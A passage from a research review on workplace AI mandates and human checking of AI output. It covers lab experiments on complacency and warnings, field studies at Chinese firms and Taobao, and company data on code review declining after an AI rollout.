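| 3: refund request | 5.63 | 4.75 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4: clinic appointments | 6.04 | 3.66 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 5: warranty claim | 5.96 | 5.14 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The last column multiplies the gap in felt accountability by the extra complacency per point. This gives a rough estimate of how much the instructions changed people's complacency. In most of the experiments, the change was a fraction of a point.

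The effect on actual decisions was also modest. In the first three experiments, each additional point of complacency went with 40% to 75% higher odds of accepting a wrong draft. By increasing complacency, a one-point fall in felt accountability raised those odds by about 11% to 17%. Apart from its effect through complacency, felt accountability had no clear effect on whether people accepted wrong drafts.

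A more serious problem is that Le and Kunz based these estimates on how accountable people said they felt, not on which instructions they had received. A conscientious person may report feeling accountable, and deny being complacent, whichever instructions they read, so random assignment doesn't fully protect the estimates from bias. The experiments make it plausible that accountability makes people more diligent, but they are weak evidence about how many more errors people would catch as a result.

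The last three experiments were about working conditions. Felt accountability mattered most when participants imagined following a complicated procedure with several other urgent tasks waiting, which is consistent with the flight-simulator research on competing tasks. Complacency was linked to less willingness to check the AI's output among participants who imagined that their work depended on a team, but not among those who imagined working independently.

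In the final experiment, the company judged some participants on whether they followed its procedure and others on the result. Complacent people were more willing to trust wrong output when judged on procedure, but not when judged on results. A usage target resembles the procedural version, since it rewards an employee for using AI whether or not the work is right. Older research supports a different kind of process accountability. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they expect to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person who cares about accuracy. Both findings may be right, because explaining one's reasoning takes more thought than showing that one followed the steps.

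### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them on their organisation charts. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weakens managers' sense of responsibility. Wiles works at Boston University and the others at a research institute of the consultancy BCG. They gave human-resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets that contained planted errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human subordinate called Alex had, although the documents were identical.

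The main measure was a score from 0 to 1, called F1, that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged passages that were errors. Among the 813 managers in the analysis, the mean score was 0.48 with the AI tool label, and the AI employee label changed it by only 0.004. The standard errors are small enough to make an average drop of more than about 0.04 unlikely. Managers missed most of the errors whatever the label, and those who believed they had used an AI tool found 41%.

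The label did matter to managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on their charts, about 23% of those surveyed. For them, the AI employee label lowered the score from 0.44 by about 0.07, or 16%, and the detection rate fell from 37% to about 30%. They also assigned nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI system. Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that such managers now think of themselves as delegating to an employee rather than working with a tool.

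Some summaries don't mention that the result applies only to this group. BCG's description of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports 18% fewer errors found as if the figure applied to all managers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also doesn't mention that there was no average effect. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports both results.

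The result for the smaller group needs to be replicated. If 23% of the managers who submitted documents came from companies with AI agents on their charts, only about 55 managers from those companies saw each label. Comparing enough subgroups will turn up a difference by chance, so it matters whether the researchers chose this comparison in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection as an outcome but does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The researchers did have a reason to expect the difference, since the label is only believable where AI employees already exist. They also found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or AI use.

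Managers in this group also asked for a second reviewer more often when they believed an AI employee had written the documents. The share rose by 22 percentage points, from 50%. Kropp described this to Rogelberg as "passing the buck", because it makes work for somebody else. However, the rules of the experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had found less than half of the errors and penalised them if they had found more. Most had found less than half, so they should have asked, and the AI employee label brought requests about 17 percentage points closer to what managers' own performance warranted. If the second reviewer reads the document properly, the company may catch more errors than before, at a higher cost. If the second reviewer also regards the AI as responsible, the errors will get through.

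### Checking in a hurry

An output target can leave less time for each item. Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects specialists by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates shown to them. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

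The AI's figures improved the estimates on average and reduced the harm that hurrying had done in the first round. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone worked without AI first. But the experts also replaced correct estimates with wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

The time limit did not make such exchanges more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Overall, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own initial one, so an expert who first estimated 40% and then saw the AI suggest 60% would typically settle a little below 50%. They relied on the AI more under time pressure, and less if they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates.

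The theory section describes an overworked reviewer who misses more errors as the time for each item falls. Rosbach and colleagues did not find this effect, but with 28 people and a fairly rare mistake they could easily have missed a moderate increase. Some of the experiments they review found that people rely more on automation when time is short, and others found that they rely less. A person in a hurry can save time either by accepting the machine's answer or by ignoring it, and which is quicker probably depends on the task. Accepting a two-page AI-written report is quicker than writing a new one, so an output target is likely to increase reliance on AI for such reports.

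The first round of the pathology experiment showed that hurrying also makes people worse at their work without AI. An employer who raises output targets and provides AI may therefore see better work than one who only raises targets, even if employees catch fewer of the AI's errors than they would with more time.

### Warning people that AI makes mistakes

Warning employees that AI makes mistakes is one of the cheapest safeguards an employer could add to a mandate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 616 participants. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether patients had an invented disease. For the first 60 images, most had help from an AI that systematically made the same kind of mistake, such as finding disease in healthy samples. They then classified 25 more images on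 their own.

In the first experiment, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The two statements mean the same, but people who read the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to keep making the AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped using it. Earlier research by Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings, although either one made people more wary than no information did. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also made people less likely to adopt its mistakes.

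The third experiment added people who worked without AI. Those who had the AI and the warning did better than those who had only the AI, but made more errors than those who worked without it. Earlier research by Vicente and Matute had found that people can do this kind of task well unaided and that the AI's errors are noticeable. If an employer required AI for work like this, quality would fall, and the warning would prevent only part of the decline. This agrees with the model by Huang and colleagues, in which people who are good at a task but poor at checking AI do worse by delegating.

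Telling people to distrust AI can also lead them to reject correct output. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough errors to do better overall. More than half the suggestions they saw were wrong, compared with perhaps 5% in ordinary work. Suppose a warning leads someone to catch 80% of errors instead of 60%, but also to reject 10% of correct items instead of 5%. In 1,000 items with 50 errors, they would catch ten more errors and wrongly reject about 48 more correct items. The warning is still worthwhile if a missed error does at least five times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true in a hospital, but it may not be for the first draft of a newsletter.

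### Better AI and careless recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a well-known experiment by Dell'Acqua, also supports the theory that better AI makes people check less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose real test scores he knew. Some recruiters had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and some had none. According to Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed the AI blindly, and made worse decisions than the other recruiters.

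Collins, who read the working paper, is sceptical. He calculates that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, so the two AI groups differed by only one percentage point. Recruiters with the weaker AI also did better on a measure that used their confidence in each decision, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and only after the analysis included extra controls.

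Collins also objects that Dell'Acqua changed the descriptions of the AI along with its accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Collins suspects that the words had more effect than the numbers. If he is right, an employer could use the better AI and describe it more modestly. The experiments by Vicente and Matute give his suspicion some support, because changing the wording changed how people treated the same AI.

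The recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They overruled it often enough to lower their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so too much trust does not fully explain their mistakes. Collins would remove the recruiters from a narrow prediction task like this one. Employers still need people to check work where a mistake would have serious consequences or where the AI lacks information that a person has, but the experiment did not test either situation.

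### Pressure to use AI

The researchers in all these experiments gave people AI output and studied what made them check it. They did not reward people for using AI or penalise them for refusing, as employers do under a mandate. The closest comparison to a mandate was between people who had AI and people who did not, and the results depended on the task. AI made Vicente and Matute's participants less accurate, Dell'Acqua's recruiters slightly more accurate and the pathologists clearly more accurate. Requiring people to work with AI can therefore harm quality even if they check as carefully as they can, or improve it even if they miss some errors.

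The same person can also be under pressure both to use AI and to be right. A lawyer may have to log 200 queries a month and still face a disciplinary hearing for citing an invented case. The experiments on stakes and accountability suggest that the threat of a hearing would make the lawyer more attentive, at least to errors the lawyer can recognise. They cannot show how much of this attention would remain if the queries took up much of the lawyer's time.

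Conditions at work also differ from those in the laboratory, in ways that could make employees either more or less likely to miss errors. Complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the 1993 experiment, as long as the entire review task set by Wiles and colleagues. An employee may see months of mostly correct output, so short experiments probably understate complacency. Errors were also unusually common in the laboratory, where often a fifth to more than half of the AI's answers were wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they rarely encounter. But employees know their subject better than online workers do, and may lose a client or a job over a mistake instead of a few dollars.

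Researchers could test mandates directly by giving half the participants a target for the number of AI queries, independently offering half of them a bonus for accurate work, and planting errors in the AI's answers. If scores varied as much as they did among the managers in the BCG experiment, about 480 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 fall in scores caused by the target. Testing whether the bonus cancels that fall would take about 1,900 people. Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers for their survey, so an experiment of this size is realistic.

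## Field experiments and staggered rollouts in which employers imposed AI use

A few employers have imposed AI on their staff in ways that let researchers estimate the effects. A Chinese education company took away some sales workers' choice about whether to use an algorithm, a Chinese medical-device company fined people who asked its chatbot too few questions, and the online marketplace Taobao assigned service workers to supervise an AI agent. All three kept detailed records of how people worked, but none recorded how many of the AI's errors workers caught.

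### Compulsory use and what workers learn from it

The learning argument for mandates relies heavily on the education company's experiment. Its sales workers booked trial lessons for prospective students, and could choose a teacher from a list or let a matching algorithm choose one. Before the experiment, they used the algorithm for about a fifth of their bookings, often the ones least likely to lead to a sale. According to *Appendices for “How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption”* by Cao, Hu and colleagues, for three weeks from the end of May 2019, 59 workers had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 could not use it at all, and 59 remained free to choose.

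According to *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, forcing workers to use the algorithm for three weeks raised their use of it over the following month by 15.8 percentage points, and they used it more for promising leads. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* gives the increase as "almost 16%", which makes it sound too small, because use rose by about three quarters from a starting level of 21%. Thirty of the 171 workers left during the experiment, but the forced and unforced groups lost almost the same share, so resignations by sceptics don't explain the result.

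The workers might have kept using the algorithm out of habit, or because they had learned that it was better than they had thought. To test these explanations, Cao and her co-authors compared each worker's conversion rate, the share of trial lessons that led to a purchase, before and during the experiment. Among workers who had spent three weeks using the algorithm, those whose conversion rate had risen most used it most afterwards. The free group showed no such pattern. Cao said in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that habit alone would not explain why later use varied with individual results.

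Data from before the experiment also support the learning explanation. When workers could choose, their use of the algorithm on one day predicted their use on the next, but the algorithm's recent sales results did not predict their use. They had apparently been acting out of habit and learning little from the outcomes. Habit may still have played some part after the experiment. Cao and colleagues' mathematical model allows for the difficulty of changing habits, and still predicts that workers with better results will increase their use more.

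The test shows that workers responded to their results, but not that they interpreted them correctly. Conversion rates rose by 1.6 percentage points on average in both the forced and free groups, and varied about as much from worker to worker in each. Much of the improvement that forced workers saw would therefore have happened anyway. Their opinion of the algorithm did become more accurate, since the algorithm performed about as well as they did and saved them effort. But if workers credit a tool for a good month, they could learn to trust a bad tool in the same way.

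The workers forced to use the algorithm also couldn't check whether another teacher would suit the student better, because the company had removed the list of available teachers from their screens. They got quick feedback, because Cao and colleagues counted a sale only if it came within 17 days. The experiment is good evidence that a short mandate can change how much people use an algorithm and what they use it for. It didn't measure whether workers became better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. A matching algorithm from 2019 also doesn't produce the fluent but false text that makes generative AI's errors hard to notice.

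### A quota of 200 queries

Gong and colleagues studied a mandate for generative AI at a medical-device company. On 1 March 2025, the company gave its non-production staff a chatbot built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained further on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

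On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. The company warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they did so repeatedly. Gong, Li and Pu (2026) report in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* that the warning applied to people with fewer than 180 queries, which left a 10% margin.

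The share of employees who had ever used the chatbot rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. Gong and colleagues don't present this rise as a measured effect of the mandate, because the mandate began in every branch at once and left none for comparison. But few employees had used the chatbot in the month it was available before the mandate, so the mandate is by far the most likely reason for the rise. About 41% of employees had still not asked a question after three months, so either the company enforced the rule loosely or many people preferred to risk the fine.

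Employees who met the target mostly stopped there. Among employees who used the chatbot in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries also rose late in the month, from about 3% of the month's total on each working day in the first half to between 7% and 8% on each of the last few days.

The figure of 31% for repeated or off-task queries covers the months under the 200-query target. Gong and colleagues, who had the full text of every query, counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same person had already submitted that month. They used a language model to classify each query as related or unrelated to work, given the employee's job and department. On a random sample of 1,000 queries, its classifications closely matched those of three human readers. Off-task queries included a groom's speech, a maths puzzle for a ten-year-old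 and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

The true amount of gaming could be higher or lower than 31%. An employee who rewords an old question, or asks something job-related without wanting the answer, is gaming the target but isn't counted. But someone may also repeat a question because the first answer was poor. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became less common when the target fell, although the chatbot had not changed.

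### Cutting the target to 100

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters halved the target. It announced the change in a memo, not a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to 100 queries immediately and eight more did so between August and December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

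Because of this confusion, some branches had switched and others had not in every month from July, which made a difference-in-differences comparison possible. The estimates account for lasting differences between employees.

After a branch switched to the lower target, its employees submitted an average of 28.69 fewer queries a month, a drop equal to 30% of the sample average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 25.97 of that drop. Non-repeated, work-related queries fell by 2.72, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated or off-task queries made up 18% of all queries under the lower target, compared with 31% under the higher one.

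The small average change in work-related queries conceals opposite changes among different employees:

| Change in monthly queries per employee | All | Repeated or off-task | Non-repeated and work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
| Employees who had submitted 180 to 220 in some month under the old target | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| All other employees | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |
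| Employees who had tried the chatbot before the mandate | −53.3 | −38.0 | −15.3 |

After the target fell to 100, people who had been aiming at the old target gave up about 20 work-related queries a month along with the pointless ones. Many who had tried the chatbot voluntarily did the same, which suggests that the higher target had led even interested employees to ask more than they found useful. Employees who had not been close to the old target asked more work-related questions after the cut, possibly because 100 seemed within reach.

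Gong and colleagues also had monthly sales figures for more than 500 sales employees. Their sales rose by 7% after the target fell. This result has attracted attention because it suggests that requiring less AI use made people more productive.

### How far to trust the estimates

Several checks suggest that queries and sales would have followed similar trends in both sets of branches without the change. They had done so beforehand, and neither branch size nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch. Employees in branches that kept the old target still stopped near 200, so news of the lower target had apparently not changed their behaviour.

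Gong and colleagues found similar results when they used a method designed for changes that happen at different times and when they excluded employees who left. They also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the real estimates for total queries, wasted queries and sales were far larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. When they allowed each branch its own time trend, the fall in work-related queries grew from 2.7 to 8.7 a month, with weak statistical support. The cut may therefore have reduced useful queries by somewhat more than the main estimate.

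Some doubt remains because local personnel managers decided how to interpret the memo, and those who quickly relieved their staff of a burden may also have managed them better in other ways. The data begin only four months before the first branches switched, so such differences had little time to show up as diverging trends.

The sales figure is the least certain part of the study. The sales staff worked in only eight branches, so an unusual event in one or two could greatly affect the estimate. Leaving out each branch in turn hardly changed it, and a statistical method suited to small numbers of branches gave a range of 1% to 14%. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well but leaves its size uncertain.

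A 7% increase in sales is also hard to explain by the drop in queries alone. If each of the roughly 30 queries that sales staff dropped had taken three minutes, they would have gained an hour and a half a month, or about 1% of their working time. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. At that rate, the cut would have raised sales by 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The extra time may have been unusually valuable because it came at the end of the month, when sales staff may be trying to close deals. Something else may also have changed in the branches that switched, or the true effect may be near the bottom of the range.

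### Why good queries are not evidence of good checking

Gong and colleagues judged the quality of the questions employees asked, which does not measure verification, because they did not see whether employees used or checked the answers. If an engineer asked a precise question about the safety standard for a catheter and pasted the wrong answer into a regulatory file, the query would still count as good. If a colleague submitted the same question twice to see whether the chatbot gave the same answer, the second query would count as repeated, even though the colleague was doing a simple kind of check.

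Higher sales don't show that employees checked more carefully either. A false claim about a competitor's product might help win an order and cause trouble only months later. A serious mistake in a technical document would probably never affect the sales figures of the person who made it.

The pointless queries probably did little harm to oversight beyond taking up time. After the cut, the average employee had nearly as many work-related answers to check but fewer pointless queries to submit, which should have left a little more time for checking. Employees also wrote clearer questions, which may have reduced errors in the answers. Both changes could have improved checking, but employees could equally have spent the extra time on other work or gone home earlier.

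Gong and colleagues compared a target of 200 with a target of 100 and have no comparable estimate for a branch with no target, so their results also don't show that removing the mandate would have helped further. First-time use rose briefly when branches switched to the lower target, so that target still brought in new users. It is unknown whether those users learned where the chatbot makes mistakes.

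### Assigning people to supervise an AI agent

Taobao, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, set no usage target but assigned customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent that answered some customers by itself. Watching for the AI's failures was part of their job, which makes the experiment more relevant to oversight than the other two. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed the August 2024 results for 647 workers. For two weeks everyone handled their own chats. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers also supervised the agent, while the other 345 continued as before.

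The agent handled only standard enquiries, which made up about 6% of chats. The supervisor could watch and take over at any time. A monitoring program also called the supervisor in if a problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, so they could not watch the agent continuously.

Standard enquiries took 16.8% less time when the AI agent handled them under supervision, but customers rated these chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of customers who came back about the same issue within a week, a sign that the first chat had not solved it. This share did not clearly change in the main analysis but rose significantly when they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, so it is uncertain whether the agent solved as many problems as people did.

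Ratings rose slightly, by 0.091 points, for the chats that supervisors still handled themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to supervisors paying more attention to these customers, and found that they spent about six seconds less per chat looking at other things. Pay may also have contributed, because supervisors received a quality bonus for the chats they handled themselves, while the paper mentions only payment by volume for the agent's chats. If the bonus did not cover the agent's chats, the multitask model would predict this shift of attention away from supervision.

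To find out when intervention helped, Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one handled entirely by a person in the other group:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Customer rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program found a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
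| The program detected frustration | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| The supervisor took over first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |

(The chat lengths convert the original logarithmic estimates into ordinary percentages. Wang and colleagues read the logarithms directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small changes but turns the 48% fall into 65%.)

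Supervisors handled technical problems well, though this took some extra time. They did much worse when the program called them in because a customer was frustrated. These requests tended to come late in the chat, and supervisors then sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem. They also made less effort to ask for information or offer solutions. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an unhappy customer.

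Lu's explanation is plausible, but one message fewer is a small difference, and there may have been less left to say. The comparison also exaggerates the damage. Although the company randomly assigned workers to supervise the agent, customers' frustration was not random. Matching on the type of enquiry and the customer's history cannot identify which customers in the other group would have become frustrated with an AI. Some customers who became frustrated with the AI would probably have given a human a low rating too. The same problem affects the comparison between early and late intervention, since supervisors may have chosen to take over the chats that looked easiest to rescue.

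Supervisors started about 19% of all takeovers, and the program prompted the rest. This could reflect automation complacency, with supervisors waiting for an alarm instead of watching. Or the program may have been quick to prompt takeovers while supervisors sensibly attended to other customers. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often the agent made a mistake that a supervisor could have seen, and how long the supervisor took to act.

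The chats in which no supervisor took over are the most worrying for oversight and the hardest to interpret. Customers rated them much lower but did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's style, not its answers. If so, the supervisors had no factual error to catch. But a customer who believes a wrong answer about a refund may not complain or return within a week, and the chat would then count as resolved.

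### No direct trial of required against voluntary use

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to required or voluntary use of generative AI and then measured how many of its errors they caught. Searches of preprints, trial registries and the wider web up to early December 2026 found none, though they may have missed unpublished or obscure work. A few studies come close in some respects.

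*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant they tested. Pairs of employees had half an hour to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan and have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript of the conversation.

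The pairs with the compulsory procedure scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others. Only 71 of 97 pairs with the procedure produced a document, while 93 of 97 pairs without it did. But the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, and many could not connect with their partner. An AI model graded the documents and tended to favour longer ones. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. Farach and colleagues show that a rigid procedure can hurt performance when it is hard to follow, but everyone had access to the same AI, and nobody counted the errors in the documents.

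Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, compared forbidden, optional and required AI use, but with only 29 people, whom he recruited separately for each condition instead of assigning them at random. They advised a company that was hiding a product defect. Those who had to use AI considered an average of 2.3 perspectives, such as the legal or the technical one, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. The number of perspectives does not show whether they noticed mistakes. The optional group also points to a problem for larger trials. Of the seven people in it who said whether they had used AI, six had not. If most participants leave an optional tool alone, comparing required with optional use mainly measures the effect of using AI, not the effect of being required to use it.

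Having a choice may protect people from the AI's errors. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could choose whether to ask for AI advice, and they asked much less often when money depended on their answers. A mandate takes away this precaution. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and money made people more likely to answer correctly, which suggests that they can compensate to some extent by thinking harder. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so comparing them cannot show the effect of losing the choice.

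The medical-device company's uneven rollout had much of what a field trial needs. If the company had kept the chatbot's answers together with the documents employees wrote from them, experts could have examined a random sample from each branch every month. They could have counted the errors in the answers, checked which ones remained in the documents, and estimated how the detection rate changed when the target fell.

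## Company records: what happened to human review after AI rollouts

Software companies rarely count the AI errors that their staff catch, but they do record who reviewed each pull request, when, and with what comments. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used these records to follow one company from well before an AI mandate until ten months after it. The study is the closest thing to direct evidence of what happens to checking under a mandate, although it measured how much people reviewed, not how many errors they found.

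### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company, which He and colleagues agreed not to name, sells customer support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the research and development staff a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months. This was an output target, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI tools and set no limit on token use.

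He and colleagues obtained the histories of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They left out pull requests that bots had opened, and separated bots' reviews and comments from people's. Separating them matters because bots wrote about half of all comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that bot activity can make people's review effort look greater than it is.

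The researchers used logs from Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to find out when each developer began using AI. A developer counted as using AI in any month they accepted at least one line from Cursor or used Claude Code. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 adopted AI and 113 never did. The logs are more reliable than people's memories but miss some use. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and 36 of the 113 had submitted at least one with that label. Counting these 36 as users made the estimated effect of AI on output larger, so these missed users probably make the main estimate a little low.

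The data cannot isolate the effect of the mandate itself, because all the engineers received the target on the same day, leaving no comparison group without it. Claude Code also arrived at about that time, and three new models followed between September 2025 and February 2026. He and colleagues instead used a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate what changed when each developer began to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months.

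Output was only about 10% higher after the mandate date once the researchers accounted for AI adoption. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it kept rising as they used AI more. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the estimates from the two most cautious methods were not clearly different from zero.

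Many developers took up Claude Code in the wave that followed the email, so the mandate's target may account for part of the gain from adopting AI, even though the change at the mandate date was small. The size of that part is unknown because some of these developers would have started anyway.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so engineers do not appear to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore received more pull requests, and longer ones.

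### Who reviewed the extra code

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. This exceeded the growth in each developer's output because the number of active developers also grew. The number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

Reviewers did not do twice as much reviewing, however. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, passing the share with human review within months of the mandate.

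These shares apply to totals of very different sizes. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, which gives roughly these numbers:

| Human review received | Early 2025, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests | Growth | Growth relative to the number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
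| None | 11 | 99 | 9-fold | 6-fold |

(The calculation assumes that the earlier shares describe the same months as the 100 pull requests.)

The number of substantive reviews therefore rose, even though their share of the total nearly halved. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

This looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of interest. The company's reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, like the reviewer with ten hours a week in the theory section. They did about as many substantive reviews as before, and most of the additional work was either approved without comment or not reviewed at all. The evidence is indirect because He and colleagues did not measure how long anyone spent reading.

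Management also chose to reduce human review late in the period, when the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An engineer who does not read a change that the company approves automatically is not being complacent. The published figures do not separate the effect of this policy from reviewers' own choices, so the fall from 89% to 68% is a poor measure of how individual behaviour changed.

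The decline in human review is reported as a trend at one company, with no comparison group, so it is not an estimate of the mandate's effect. A company this enthusiastic about AI might have introduced AI reviewers without a mandate. The argument for blaming the mandate has three steps: it encouraged people to use AI, AI use raised output, and output outgrew the reviewers' capacity. The evidence for the second and third steps is good, but the first is inferred from the timing.

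The company's pull requests also took longer to complete. At the peak in 2025, nine in ten merged pull requests were complete within about 66 hours of the first piece of work, and that time later fell. For pull requests with a substantive review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall delay shrank because fewer pull requests had to wait for a substantive review.

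### Reviewers did not wave AI-written code through

He and colleagues tested whether reviewers gave AI-written code less attention than other code. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging.

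The 20% increase in time includes nights, meetings and any days when the pull request sat untouched, so it does not mean that people spent 20% longer reading. The extra comments are better evidence of attention. He and colleagues attribute them to more engaged reviewers rather than worse code, because the number of revision rounds did not rise. The comments may also be questions from reviewers trying to work out what the code was for.

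Other research has also found that AI-written code takes at least as much discussion as code written by people, but the findings differ on what form that discussion takes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more review rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

The comparison is limited because the AI label was not assigned at random, and by April 2026 about 90% of pull requests had it. The few changes that developers still wrote without AI may have been unusual, for instance small corrections that a colleague could approve in a minute. Adjusting for size removes only part of this problem. Still, the result suggests that human review declined across the company, not only for code that reviewers knew came from AI.

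### Whether quality suffered

Less human review may do little harm if the code is just as good. He and his colleagues looked for signs of trouble after merging and found few. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the project's store of code) than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs.

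If review had become much worse, both signs should have been stronger. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people would have caught. New models may also have made fewer mistakes. Some changes that people stopped reviewing may have been so simple that a reviewer would have found nothing.

Both measures can miss serious problems, though. Nobody reverts or repairs a security hole that hasn't been discovered. Code that works but is hard to understand may cost the company money for years without being reverted. The test for follow-up fixes counts only repairs that the original author makes within 14 days, so it misses repairs by colleagues and later repairs. The test is also noisy because authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of merged pull requests, presumably often for unrelated reasons.

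The growth in bug fixes may be a warning sign. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while pull requests of all kinds had grown 1.8-fold. They treat this as evidence that developers were doing real work and not padding their numbers, but it is also what one would expect if the new code contained more bugs. They had no access to the company's list of reported faults, so they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. Some of the increase may not be real, since AI tools write pull request titles that make bug fixes easier to recognise.

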